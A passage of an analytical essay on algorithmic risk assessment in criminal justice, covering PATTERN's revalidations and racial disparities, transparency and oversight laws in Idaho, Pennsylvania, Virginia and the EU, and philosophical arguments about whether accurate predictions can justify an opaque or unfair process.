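The Justice Department first announced that it would reassess 14,170 people. It then revised its report and limited the immediate correction to the misprinted points and cut-off, which meant reassessing only 1,745. It postponed changing the weights until it could consult an independent committee and get the attorney general's approval. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) set out a rebuilt version, which the department adopted in April 2022. It is reasonable to consult before changing a tool, but the delay disadvantaged prisoners, who were rated for about 15 months after the first review using weights that the department knew came from faulty data.

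The department changed some cut-offs at the same time. Connecticut Public's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released from* (2022) reports the department's estimate that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might now qualify as minimum or low risk. The department did not change the cut-offs for violence, citing public safety.

Moving a cut-off changes who qualifies, but not how likely people in each group with a given score are to reoffend. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested the rebuilt tool on 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The tool ranked people reasonably well, with AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. But Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, and this gap had grown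 since the previous review. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score.

| Men rated medium or high on the general scale | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 41% | 19% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 23% | 37% |
| Predictive value | 66% | 72% |

In the COMPAS dispute, the developer could answer complaints about false positives by saying that a medium or high score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants. That defence is weaker for PATTERN's general scale, because Black men had more false positives and their medium or high ratings were also more often wrong. The two measures conflict on the violence scale, where Black men again had more false positives but were about five percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for violence. Correcting both scales would therefore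 lower Black men's general scores and raise their violence scores. Because a person's final risk category is the higher of the two, it isn't obvious how many more Black men would qualify for early release.

The Act also requires the department to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible". The National Institute of Justice calls these disparities its leading concern about PATTERN, and the Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to count convictions instead of arrests. By the 2024 review, neither agency had produced a fix, and the requirement to measure disparities had been much more effective than the requirement to reduce them.

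### Openness in Idaho

Idaho's legislature passed its law on pretrial risk tools in 2019 with almost no opposition. According to the Idaho Legislature's *H0118*, the Senate voted 33–0 and the House gave its final approval 60–0. The governor signed the bill on 28 March, and it took effect on 1 July.

Idaho Code's *Pretrial risk assessment tools* (2019) requires all pretrial tools to be "transparent". The public may inspect, audit and test the data and records that builders used to develop or validate a tool, and builders and users may not invoke trade secrecy to keep those records out of a court case. When a court considers a score, either side may review all the calculations and data behind it.

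If police had arrested Owen in Idaho and the court had used a commercial tool, his lawyer could have learned how many points each answer added. Idaho's law also gives the public a right to the kind of data and code that the federal consultants needed to discover that many of PATTERN's weights were wrong, even though the points themselves were already public. An outside researcher could have used that material to look for similar mistakes in the Idaho tool.

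The law covers only tools that recommend bail or conditions of release, so it would not have helped Loomis, who was challenging his sentence. It also has an effect only if someone uses it, and a public defender may be unable to afford a statistician to read a tool's development data.

The sponsor's original version of the Idaho bill would also have required proof that a tool was free of bias against protected groups before any court used it, according to Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*. The bill met opposition in committee while it contained that requirement, according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, and the final law omits it. The requirement would have been hard to apply because a tool usually can't equalise both predictive values and error rates across groups, so officials would have had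 to choose which kind of bias to forbid.

Without the requirement, a county could comply with the 2019 law while using an open tool that predicted badly. The Idaho Supreme Court addressed part of this problem in *In Re* (2024), an order it issued as manager of the court system rather than in a lawsuit. From 1 January 2025, judges may consider only pretrial tools the court has approved. It approved two, the PSA and Virginia's VPRAI, because researchers had validated them nationally. Judges may keep using each tool only if it is validated locally within five years, and every five years after that.

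Idaho therefore requires both openness and local testing for risk tools used at bail, which none of the five court rulings on risk scores did. The first deadline for testing is in January 2030, and until then an Idaho judge can rely on a score without any evidence that the tool works in Idaho.

### Public deliberation in Pennsylvania

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk tool for judges, which took the commission nine years. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) was its fifth published proposal, after earlier ones in 2015, 2017 and 2018. By law, the commission had to hold hearings at which prosecutors, police, public defenders, law professors and any other interested person could testify. It held five in December 2018 and planned three more for August 2019. The legislature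 could reject the final version within 90 days of its publication.

This is close to the process that Eaglin recommends, and it changed the tool. Master's students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the fourth proposal and found that 48% of the people it classed as high risk did not reoffend. The commission replied that the tool had also identified 77% of those who did reoffend. The two sides were using different measures, much as ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS had. The commission still accepted some of the students' advice. It dropped a separate scale for crimes against people, because under 5% of offenders went on to commit one and the scale produced too many false positives. It also raised the cut-off for high risk from 10 points to 12 on an 18-point scale, which reduced the share of people classed as high risk from about 16% to under 5%.

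The commission had been reluctant to move the cut-off. It had earlier voted to stop choosing cut-offs by weighing false positives against false negatives, and instead to set the high-risk cut-off one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) above the average. It said this rule would avoid a "political/unsystematic process". But any cut-off trades one kind of mistake against the other, and a rule based on the spread of scores only leaves that trade unstated. The commission still had to decide in the end whether too many people were in the high-risk group.

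Pennsylvania's commission also considered removing gender from its tool after witnesses raised constitutional concerns. It kept gender because its analysis found that removal would have put 14% of women in the high-risk group instead of about 8%, with no effect on men. A private vendor might make this kind of decision without telling anyone, but the commission published three options with their effects and its reasons for choosing one.

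The most important change came from the Pennsylvania Bar Association, which voted unanimously to oppose the tool but suggested that judges didn't need to see the score if the purpose was to get them more information. The commission agreed. It approved the tool by 7 votes to 2 in September 2019, according to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, people with unusually low and unusually high scores get the same note, "Additional Information Recommended", on their sentencing form, which doesn't give the risk category.

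The tool that resulted from years of public deliberation protects defendants from a frightening label, but it gives the people in the courtroom less information about the individual case than an earlier proposal would have. That proposal would have given the judge a page listing each risk factor, its points and the tool's accuracy. Now a defendant may learn only that a computer has flagged the case. A determined lawyer could still work out the score, because the proposed regulation included the scoring scale.

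Critics weren't satisfied either. The ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil liberties group, wrote that thousands of residents had spoken out against using risk tools at sentencing. Most of them opposed having a tool at all, but the 2010 law required the commission to adopt one. Someone who thinks legitimacy requires public authorisation has to choose between the elected legislature's vote in 2010 and the public testimony at hearings years later. The legislature has the better claim to speak for the whole state, but its members voted before there was a tool to examine.

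The hearings shaped what the tool does, but they couldn't make judges act on it after it took effect on 1 July 2020. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* require courts to use the tool to identify cases that need more information, but the state only encourages them to set up procedures for getting it. A judge can therefore comply without changing their practice. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study, presents the tool as an example of a reform that met resistance inside the courts.

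### A human decision-maker in Virginia

Virginia's 2025 law covers far more decisions than Idaho's. It applies to pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation, parole and the treatment of prisoners. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) defines an AI-based tool as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. This definition is broad enough to include software for an ordinary points table like the PSA, as well as machine learning. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) in The JCR, a court reporters' magazine.

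The law requires the judge or other responsible official to make each decision, and prohibits any decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". It doesn't define involvement, so a judge who approved a recommendation after glancing at it for ten seconds would probably comply. Plural Policy's bill summary, *HB 1642* (2025), describes a stricter rule under which a tool's output could not be the "sole basis" for a decision, but those words don't appear in the codified law.

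Even the stricter wording might have changed little, since a judge can nearly always give a second reason for a decision. But it would have given defence lawyers an argument to make. Under the present law, they would have to show that no human was involved in the decision, which is almost never true in a courtroom.

The law also allows "any challenge or objection permitted by law" to the use of a recommendation. This confirms rights defendants already have, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose a formula, test a tool or record how much a judge relied on it. Green found that people mostly can't correct a tool's mistakes, so an outcome theorist has little reason to expect the law to improve decisions. A follower of Tasioulas can defend the law more easily because it makes an official answerable for each decision, but would still want that official to have weighed the case, which the law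 doesn't guarantee.

### The European Union's combination

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by how dangerous lawmakers thought they were. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on personality traits or on profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban doesn't cover software that helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already connect that person to it.

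The word "solely" matters as much here as it would have in Virginia. A system that predicted who would commit burglary from age, address and personality alone would be illegal, but a tool that supports a probation officer's assessment of a convicted burglar falls outside the ban because the officer also considers the conviction and the rest of the file. The ban therefore reflects something like Duff's view that officials may not treat people as dangerous before their own conduct has shown that they are, but it does not affect most risk tools for convicted people.

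Those tools generally count as "high-risk" if they are AI systems and police, prison or probation authorities use them to assess the chance of reoffending. Their developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties might not apply to a simple points table, since the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and it isn't clear how much inference a system must do to qualify.

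The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an official uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This addresses what Purves and Davis call implementation opacity, because officials would have to say how much a score had counted. The right falls short of what Idaho gives defendants at bail, because it doesn't include the calculations behind a score. The EU's public register of high-risk systems won't help much either, since law enforcement tools go in a section the public can't see.

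### Louisiana's parole law and Michigan's prison pilot

Under the 2024 parole law that ProPublica investigated, Louisiana denied Calvin Alexander a hearing solely because of his TIGER risk rating. Such a law would be hard to reconcile with Virginia's rule that an official must make every parole decision.

In the First Step Act, Congress also made early release depend on a risk category, but it required PATTERN to include things that prisoners can change, such as completing programmes, and ordered repeated reassessment. In Louisiana, Alexander's classes and clean record did not affect his eligibility. Yet elected representatives voted for Louisiana's law, which gives it a public authorisation that many risk tools lack. If a procedural account required only authorisation, it would provide no grounds for objecting to his case. The procedural objection has to be that he had no chance to answer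 and that no official considered what he had done.

Michigan's prison system plans to use a risk tool for lower-stakes decisions. According to InternetUA's *ШІ вирішуватиме, у яких умовах тримати ув’язнених* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology news site, the state divides prisoners among five security levels, and a panel of prison staff has decided who goes where. In a pilot due to start in December 2026, the panel will use software from Recidiviz, a non-profit that grew out of a Google project, to forecast violence in prison. The software won't decide who goes free, but a prisoner's level also affects access to programmes, and missing those could matter at a later parole hearing.

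The corrections department claims about 30% better accuracy but doesn't explain what the figure measures. Suppose that of every 100 prisoners whom the present system marks as likely to be violent, 20 are. If the claim means that the predictive value rises by 30%, then 26 of every 100 prisoners the software marks would be violent, and it would still mark 74 wrongly. If it means that the total number of mistakes falls by 30%, the benefit could be much larger. An outcome theorist can't use the figure to justify the pilot without knowing which meaning is intended, what the department compared the software with, and whether it tested the software on Michigan prisoners whose data weren't used to build it.

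The department could use a pilot to find out, by having staff record their own choice of level before they see the software's forecast and then comparing both with what happens. That would also show whether staff ever depart from the forecast, and whether they are right when they do.

Agencies can get advice on how to plan such a test. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a framework in March 2026 to guide them through buying and using AI. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces three worked examples that followed in September, one of them on classification tools in state prisons. They apply the framework step by step, covering who will use a tool, for what purpose, on whom, with what data and with how much capacity for oversight. The examples are hypothetical and don't endorse or reject any product.

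This is useful because the same software can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. Recidiviz's forecasts might be good enough to choose between two housing units but not to deny someone a parole hearing. The framework is only guidance, however, and agencies have no legal duty to follow it.

### Whether anyone enforces the rules

Of these rules, the federal duty to review PATTERN has the longest public record of enforcement. It worked because Congress specified what the review must contain and required the government to publish it, which let outsiders see the scoring errors and racial disparities. However, the agency in charge of the review belongs to the same department that runs the prisons, and it has not kept to the yearly schedule. Reviews appeared in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*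 listed no later review.

So far, the reviews have measured reoffending only among people who left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, using scores that researchers calculated afterwards. The next review, which is overdue, was to be the first to include people whom prisons had scored and who might have earned extra credits. Until the department publishes it, the reviews can show that the tool predicts reoffending, but not how people fared after prisons used it to decide who could leave early. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new First Step Act office, whose jobs include monitoring compliance with the law and evaluating results.

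Prisoners have had less success enforcing the Act themselves. Frank Delorenzo, who was serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery, took every programme the prison offered him. His general score fell from 68 to 55, one point above the medium range. He calculated that even if he completed everything available, he would reach only medium before his release and so could never use his credits. He argued that this broke the Act's promise of a "meaningful opportunity" for prisoners to reduce their risk classification.

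In *Delorenzo v. Nunley*, a federal judge dismissed the claim (Ballou, 2025). He held that the Act guarantees a chance to reach a lower classification, not a chance to shorten the sentence, and that Delorenzo could still move from high to medium. This is a fair reading of the text, but moving to medium would not get Delorenzo released earlier, which was why he wanted a lower score.

Virginia's law is even harder to enforce, because it doesn't require anyone to record how a human was involved. If a judge approved every recommendation without reading the file, there might be no evidence of it. The Utah and Dane County trials reported how often judges departed from the tool's recommendations. Virginia could require courts to report the same for each tool, and an unusually low rate would at least be a reason to investigate.

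Idaho's local testing requirement has the clearest penalty. Judges there must stop considering the PSA if nobody has validated it in the state by January 2030. Congress set no such penalty for a late review of PATTERN, so federal prisons can keep using its scores however long the next review takes.

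## Whether good results can excuse a poor process

Most real risk tools are somewhat accurate and somewhat open, so it can be hard to tell whether a critic cares about accuracy or openness. Someone who objects to the secrecy of COMPAS may think defendants are owed an explanation, or may only suspect that the secrecy hides mistakes. Two imaginary tools help separate these reasons: a completely secret one that is always right, and an open lottery that predicts nothing.

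### A secret tool that is always right

Suppose a county has a tool that identifies, without error, everyone who would seriously assault someone if released. The county detains those people and nobody else. Everyone knows the tool is always right, but only the company that built it knows how it works. The tool flags Owen, who would have broken a stranger's jaw the following week if released.

Most complaints about risk tools don't apply here. There are no false positives in any group, an appeal would correct nothing, and a better lawyer could not have got Owen a more accurate score. By Arneson's standard, Owen has no complaint about legitimacy unless some other practice would have produced better results.

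The philosopher Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, gives a reason to doubt that good results can excuse a poor process. He thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that people have authority just because they know best, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

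Estlund objects to rule by experts mainly because people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. That objection has little force here, because everyone agrees that the tool is always right about what Owen would do. But a perfect forecast doesn't settle whether preventing a broken jaw justifies jail, how long Owen should stay there, or whether close supervision would have been enough. Someone still had to decide those questions, and if the county did so in secret too, Owen could fairly complain that he had no chance to argue against its choices.

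It is harder to say whether Owen also has a complaint about the secret formula. On Danaher's account in *The Threat of Algocracy*, he does. Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software stores each item wherever there is space, so that workers can't find anything without its help. The workers know the purpose of the system but can't follow how it works. Danaher thinks citizens need to understand more than this when the state uses force against them. They must be able to examine the factors behind a decision, even if they know the system tends to get good results. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of officials' duties to them. On that view, Owen's ignorance of the formula isn't enough, and his lawyer would have to identify a violation that the secrecy led to.

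Owen probably has a complaint, but a limited one. Suppose the county's only alternative were an open tool that jailed 50 harmless people and released Owen. Those 50 people and the stranger with the broken jaw would have much stronger complaints than he does.

However, a county couldn't easily find out that it had such a tool. If it detained everyone the tool marked, none of them would get the chance to commit an assault, so nobody would see whether the forecasts were right. The county could release some of them at random to check, but if the tool were perfect, every release would lead to an assault. Real courts have the same difficulty, which is one reason outside experts need to examine how a tool works. A vendor can't argue that openness is unnecessary by assuming that its tool is accurate.

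### An open and equal lottery

Now suppose the county has 100 defendants, 20 of whom would commit a serious offence if released, and decides to jail 20 people. It writes all 100 names on slips and draws 20. Everyone has the same chance, anyone can watch the draw, and nobody's race or neighbourhood makes any difference.

On average, the lottery would jail four people who would have offended and 16 who wouldn't. A tool with a predictive value of 50% would jail ten of each, so it would prevent six more offences and jail six fewer people who wouldn't have offended. Someone who cares only about fair procedure has no obvious reason to prefer the tool.

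In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund uses a similar example to argue against the view that democratic decisions are legitimate just because voting is fair. Tossing a coin between two policies would be at least as fair as a vote, and much cheaper. But he thinks it would give people no strong moral reason to obey the result and officials no strong justification for enforcing it. He concludes that a legitimate procedure must also have some tendency to reach good decisions.

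Most proceduralists can reply that they value more than equal chances. The county can explain how the draw works, but it can't give any reason for jailing one defendant rather than another. Tasioulas and Vredenburgh would object to that on grounds other than accuracy.

But a requirement to hear people and consider reasons isn't enough. Estlund imagines citizens who debate a question thoroughly and then choose at random among the options that still have support. A bail judge could similarly listen to Owen for an hour, let both lawyers speak, and then toss a coin between their proposals. Owen would have had a full hearing, but it would have made no difference to the decision. If the proceduralist answers that the judge must follow the better argument, Estlund replies that "better" then means better by a standard independent of the hearing. The proceduralist has therefore accepted that it matters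 whether the court tends to get the right answer.

A lottery is still a sensible way to choose when, for example, a support programme has ten places and 30 people who would benefit equally. The lottery for jail is different because the defendants pose different risks, and the county has evidence about who poses more.

### Authority that survives mistakes

Estlund's own view, "epistemic proceduralism", combines the two concerns, and his model is the jury. If a jury convicts an innocent person after a proper trial, the jailer shouldn't release the prisoner because he disagrees with the verdict, and if it acquits a guilty person, the neighbours shouldn't punish that person themselves. The verdict has moral force, within limits, even when it is wrong. But it wouldn't have that force if juries decided at random, so part of its force must come from the tendency of trials to reach the right verdict.

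Estlund contrasts this with a "correctness theory", on which a decision is legitimate only if it is right. That theory would work especially badly for decisions based on risk. Owen's detention would be legitimate only if he would have offended if released. Nobody could ever find out whether he would have, so each jailer would have to guess whether the detention was legitimate.

On Estlund's view, a legitimate procedure must do better than chance and be the most reliable of the procedures that people could accept from any reasonable point of view. A conscientious citizen's objection can block a justification even if it is mistaken, but the objection of someone who rejects equal treatment because he thinks his race should rule can't. A court using a risk tool would therefore have to show that the whole process, including the judge and the hearing, sorts defendants better than chance, and that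 no other acceptable process is more reliable. A secret tool could be more accurate than an open one and still fail this test, if people could reasonably refuse to accept a formula they can't examine.

Defendants don't consent to the PSA, but Estlund doesn't think authority always needs actual consent. He imagines a place with no criminal courts where some people propose trial by jury, and argues that it would be wrong for the others to refuse. If so, they are bound as though they had agreed. It might also be wrong to refuse a bail court that used a published, well-tested points table if the alternative were judges relying on hunches. Refusal is much harder to call wrong when a company won't reveal how its tool works.

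Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, accepts the general structure but thinks "better than chance" is far too easy a test. He imagines a court that decides guilt by tossing a coin weighted to be right 50.01% of the time. Few people would accept its verdicts. He also mentions the outrage over footage of police officers in Georgia using a coin toss to decide whether to arrest a speeding driver. In Monaghan's view, a procedure can make its mistaken decisions legitimate only if it is highly reliable, doesn't fail in predictable ways and doesn't concentrate its failures on one part of the population.

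Monaghan explains predictable failure with an ordinary world map, which correctly shows that Germany is larger than Belgium but makes Greenland look about as large as Africa. A risk tool can likewise be reliable for some people but not for others. Canada's prison service had known for years that its tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, so on his view it couldn't excuse a wrong result for Jeffrey Ewert as an honest mistake.

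It matters who bears the errors, because results can be good on average and still be terrible for one group. Suppose a court decides 1,000 people's cases and gets 900 right. If all 100 mistakes fall on a minority of 200 people, the court is wrong about half of that group. Its members have little reason to accept the court's decisions just because it does well for everyone else.

This condition is difficult to apply to risk tools. Monaghan asks only for failures to be "relatively uniformly distributed", and does not specify which measure to use or how much inequality is too much. In the Broward County data, COMPAS misclassified similar shares of Black and white defendants (36% and 33%), but its false positive rates for the two groups differed widely.

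### Three claims about process

People who say that process matters may mean any of three things:

- Process is evidence of good results. Openness lets outsiders find mistakes, and hearings bring out facts that the file leaves out.
- Process is valuable in itself. People deserve reasons and a hearing even when these change nothing, but other values can outweigh this.
- A decent process and decent results are both necessary. A tool must reach a minimum standard on each, and doing very well on one doesn't make up for failing the other.

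Suppose courts using an open tool wrongly jail 60 people in every 1,000, while courts using a secret one wrongly jail 50 and prevent just as much crime. Someone who values process only as evidence of good results should choose the secret tool, if good independent evidence supports the figures. Someone who values openness in itself must decide whether it is worth wrongly jailing ten more people in every 1,000. Someone who thinks openness is a minimum requirement must reject the secret tool.

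The last position becomes harder to defend as the difference in the number of people wrongly jailed grows. If the secret tool wrongly jailed only five people, insisting on the open one would mean jailing 55 more harmless people. A defender could say that the requirement of openness can be overridden when the stakes are high enough, as Lazar allows for authorisation, but would then be weighing openness against results after all.

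Danaher prefers a mixed account because a purely outcome-based one would allow a court to torture witnesses whenever torture produced more accurate verdicts, while a purely procedural one would allow it to keep using a respectful process that it knew led to terrible decisions. He also points out that the distinction between procedure and outcome isn't sharp. An outcome theorist could count the witness's suffering as one of the results. On a mixed account, the suffering counts against the court whether it is classed as part of the procedure or as a result.

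The table shows whether a court could legitimately use each of four kinds of tool. "Accurate" here means accurate enough to improve on the available alternatives.

| Tool | Only results matter | Only procedure matters | Both matter and can be traded | A minimum of both is necessary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate and open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate and secret | Yes | No | If the better results outweigh the secrecy | No |
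| Inaccurate and open | No | Yes | If the openness outweighs the worse results | No |
| Inaccurate and secret | No | No | No | No |

Procedural and outcome-based accounts disagree only about tools that combine good results with a poor process, or the reverse. Wisconsin's justices couldn't have determined whether COMPAS was such a tool. They knew it was secret, but without a local validation they couldn't tell whether it was accurate.

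### Whether courts should act on predictions at all

Some critics would answer "no" throughout the table, because they think it is wrong to detain or punish people for what they are likely to do, however accurate and open the forecast. Citing the criminologist Lucia Zedner, Narayanan describes pretrial detention based on risk as "precrime", since the state locks people up to prevent a future crime rather than to punish a past one. Zedner and the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth accept that the state must protect its citizens, but ask how it can do so while treating people as responsible agents.

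In *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, Duff (2013) bases a similar concern on the trust that citizens owe one another and the state owes them. He argues that the presumption of innocence applies outside the trial as well as during it. For example, English prosecutors may not put someone on trial without a realistic prospect of conviction, because even being a defendant is a burden. Even evidence strong enough to justify a trial doesn't justify treating the defendant as guilty. On this view, it would be strange if a statistical forecast justified treating Owen as guilty of a crime he hasn't committed and nobody has accused him of.

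The legal scholar Harcourt (2006) argues in *Against Prediction* for a presumption against using predictions in policing and punishment, and proposes more random selection instead. *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling smart prediction* quotes his concern that the apparent success of these tools has made theories of punishment that suit them seem more natural. Harcourt thinks people should work out what punishment is for before asking whether prediction has any place in it.

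Random selection is easier to defend for police checks than for jail. Stopping every twentieth car spreads a small burden over all drivers, while jailing every fifth defendant places a very large one on people the court has no particular reason to hold.

Sapir, in *Against Prevention?*, points out that Harcourt's criticism applies as much to predictions by psychologists and other experts as to statistical ones. A court that accepted this criticism would have to stop detaining people to prevent crime, or find a justification that didn't depend on how it made the forecast. It couldn't simply replace its risk tool with a probation officer's judgment about who seemed dangerous.

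### Prediction within the limits of desert

In *Preventive Justice*, Slobogin (2021) defends prediction as a way to send fewer people to prison. Under his proposal, the seriousness of the crime sets a range of sentences, and risk determines when within that range the person is released. He suggests three to ten years for armed robbery and one to three for burglary. An armed robber would serve three years and then go free unless a parole board of experts, using a risk tool, found a high risk of violent crime. Even then, the board would have to consider whether a programme outside prison could protect the public.

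Slobogin uses a wide range because he doubts that anyone can say exactly what a crime deserves. In his study with Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, participants proposed anything from no time to four years for stealing a pie. When an owner let his pit bulls escape and they killed someone, the proposals ran from one day in prison to the death penalty. These answers show that people disagree, but some participants may be wrong about what the crimes deserve. Ashworth and the legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch want much narrower ranges, which would leave little room for prediction.

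Suppose 100 armed robbers would now serve six years each, or 600 years in total. If, under the proposal, the board released 70 of them after three years and kept the other 30 for the full ten, the total would fall to 510 years. But those 30 would each serve four years longer than they do now, some of them to prevent crimes they would never have committed. The total would rise if the board kept more than 42 people for ten years, so the proposal reduces imprisonment only if the board marks fairly few people as high risk.

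Critics object that such a system would punish people for traits they didn't choose, such as youth. Slobogin replies that a trait is only evidence. A murder trial may consider that the defendant was married to the victim, and nobody thinks this punishes him for being married. Age can likewise be evidence of what someone will choose to do. He adds that many of his critics already let young offenders off more lightly, which also treats people differently because of a trait.

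This is a good answer to the claim that courts may never consider unchosen traits, but a less successful one to Duff's concern. Evidence in a murder trial has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did something, while a risk score gives only a probability that someone will do something later, and that person can still decide not to.

The main question is how to justify the years after the minimum. Slobogin says that three years satisfies what an armed robber deserves, so the next seven are for preventing crime. He can argue that ten years wouldn't be undeserved either, and that the robber became liable to the whole range by committing the robbery. Someone who rejects this argument could still accept Slobogin's ranges but release everyone after three years.

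Slobogin's defence of prediction doesn't extend to secret tools. He would give prisoners a lawyer, access to the formula, and the right to challenge the facts and present results from another risk tool. In the table's terms, he comes close to requiring a minimum of both accuracy and openness.

### Sabera's pluralist proposal

Sabera rejects predictive punishment as part of a wider proposal that has separate rules for desert and crime prevention. Under the first rule, which covers punishment and policing, the state may not punish anyone more than their own actions deserve. Under the second, it should judge long-term policies, such as education and reducing poverty, by their consequences while respecting people's rights. The first rule takes priority.

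Sabera thinks nobody should be punished or locked up solely for a possible future harm, however grave, because people can reflect on their dangerous inclinations and control them. She applies this even to the question of whether a time traveller should kill the young Hitler. Her exception for people whose own actions are highly suspicious is narrow, because many such actions, like preparing for an armed robbery, are already crimes.

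The secret tool that is always right is the hardest case for Sabera's view. If Owen has done nothing suspicious, the court would have to release him even though everyone knew he would break a stranger's jaw. Sabera can say that he is still able to choose differently, but in this example he won't. Real tools never offer that certainty. Her claim that the state should wait for people to act is much more plausible when about half of those a tool flags would do no harm.

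### Bail, sentencing and parole

Slobogin's limits don't carry over to bail, because an unconvicted defendant doesn't yet deserve any punishment. This makes detention based on a forecast hardest to justify at the bail stage. Duff's account suggests distinguishing a forecast that Owen will miss his hearing from a forecast that he will commit some new crime, because only the first concerns a duty he already has as a defendant, which is to appear in court. The burden that a forecast leads to also matters. A simple process may be enough if the result is a text message reminder, since a wrong forecast would then do him almost no harm, but a wrong forecast that leads to jail could make him lose his job.

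At sentencing, the court has established what the person did, and the crime can set a maximum sentence. But good forecasts can do less to excuse a poor process there than at bail, because they don't show what punishment the person deserves. Using low scores to shorten sentences is easier to defend than using high scores to lengthen them, although people with high scores still serve longer than people with low scores because of a forecast.

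The objection to prediction is weakest at parole if the original sentence was no longer than the person deserved. A prisoner kept until the end of such a sentence because of a risk score still hasn't served more than he deserved. But the case for a careful process is stronger at parole, because the prisoner has often spent years showing how he behaves and the board usually has more time than a bail court. Louisiana therefore can't cite urgency as a reason for denying Calvin Alexander a hearing. Slobogin's proposal would also put the burden on the state, so a moderate risk rating wouldn't be enough to keep Alexander in prison once he had served the minimum for his crime.
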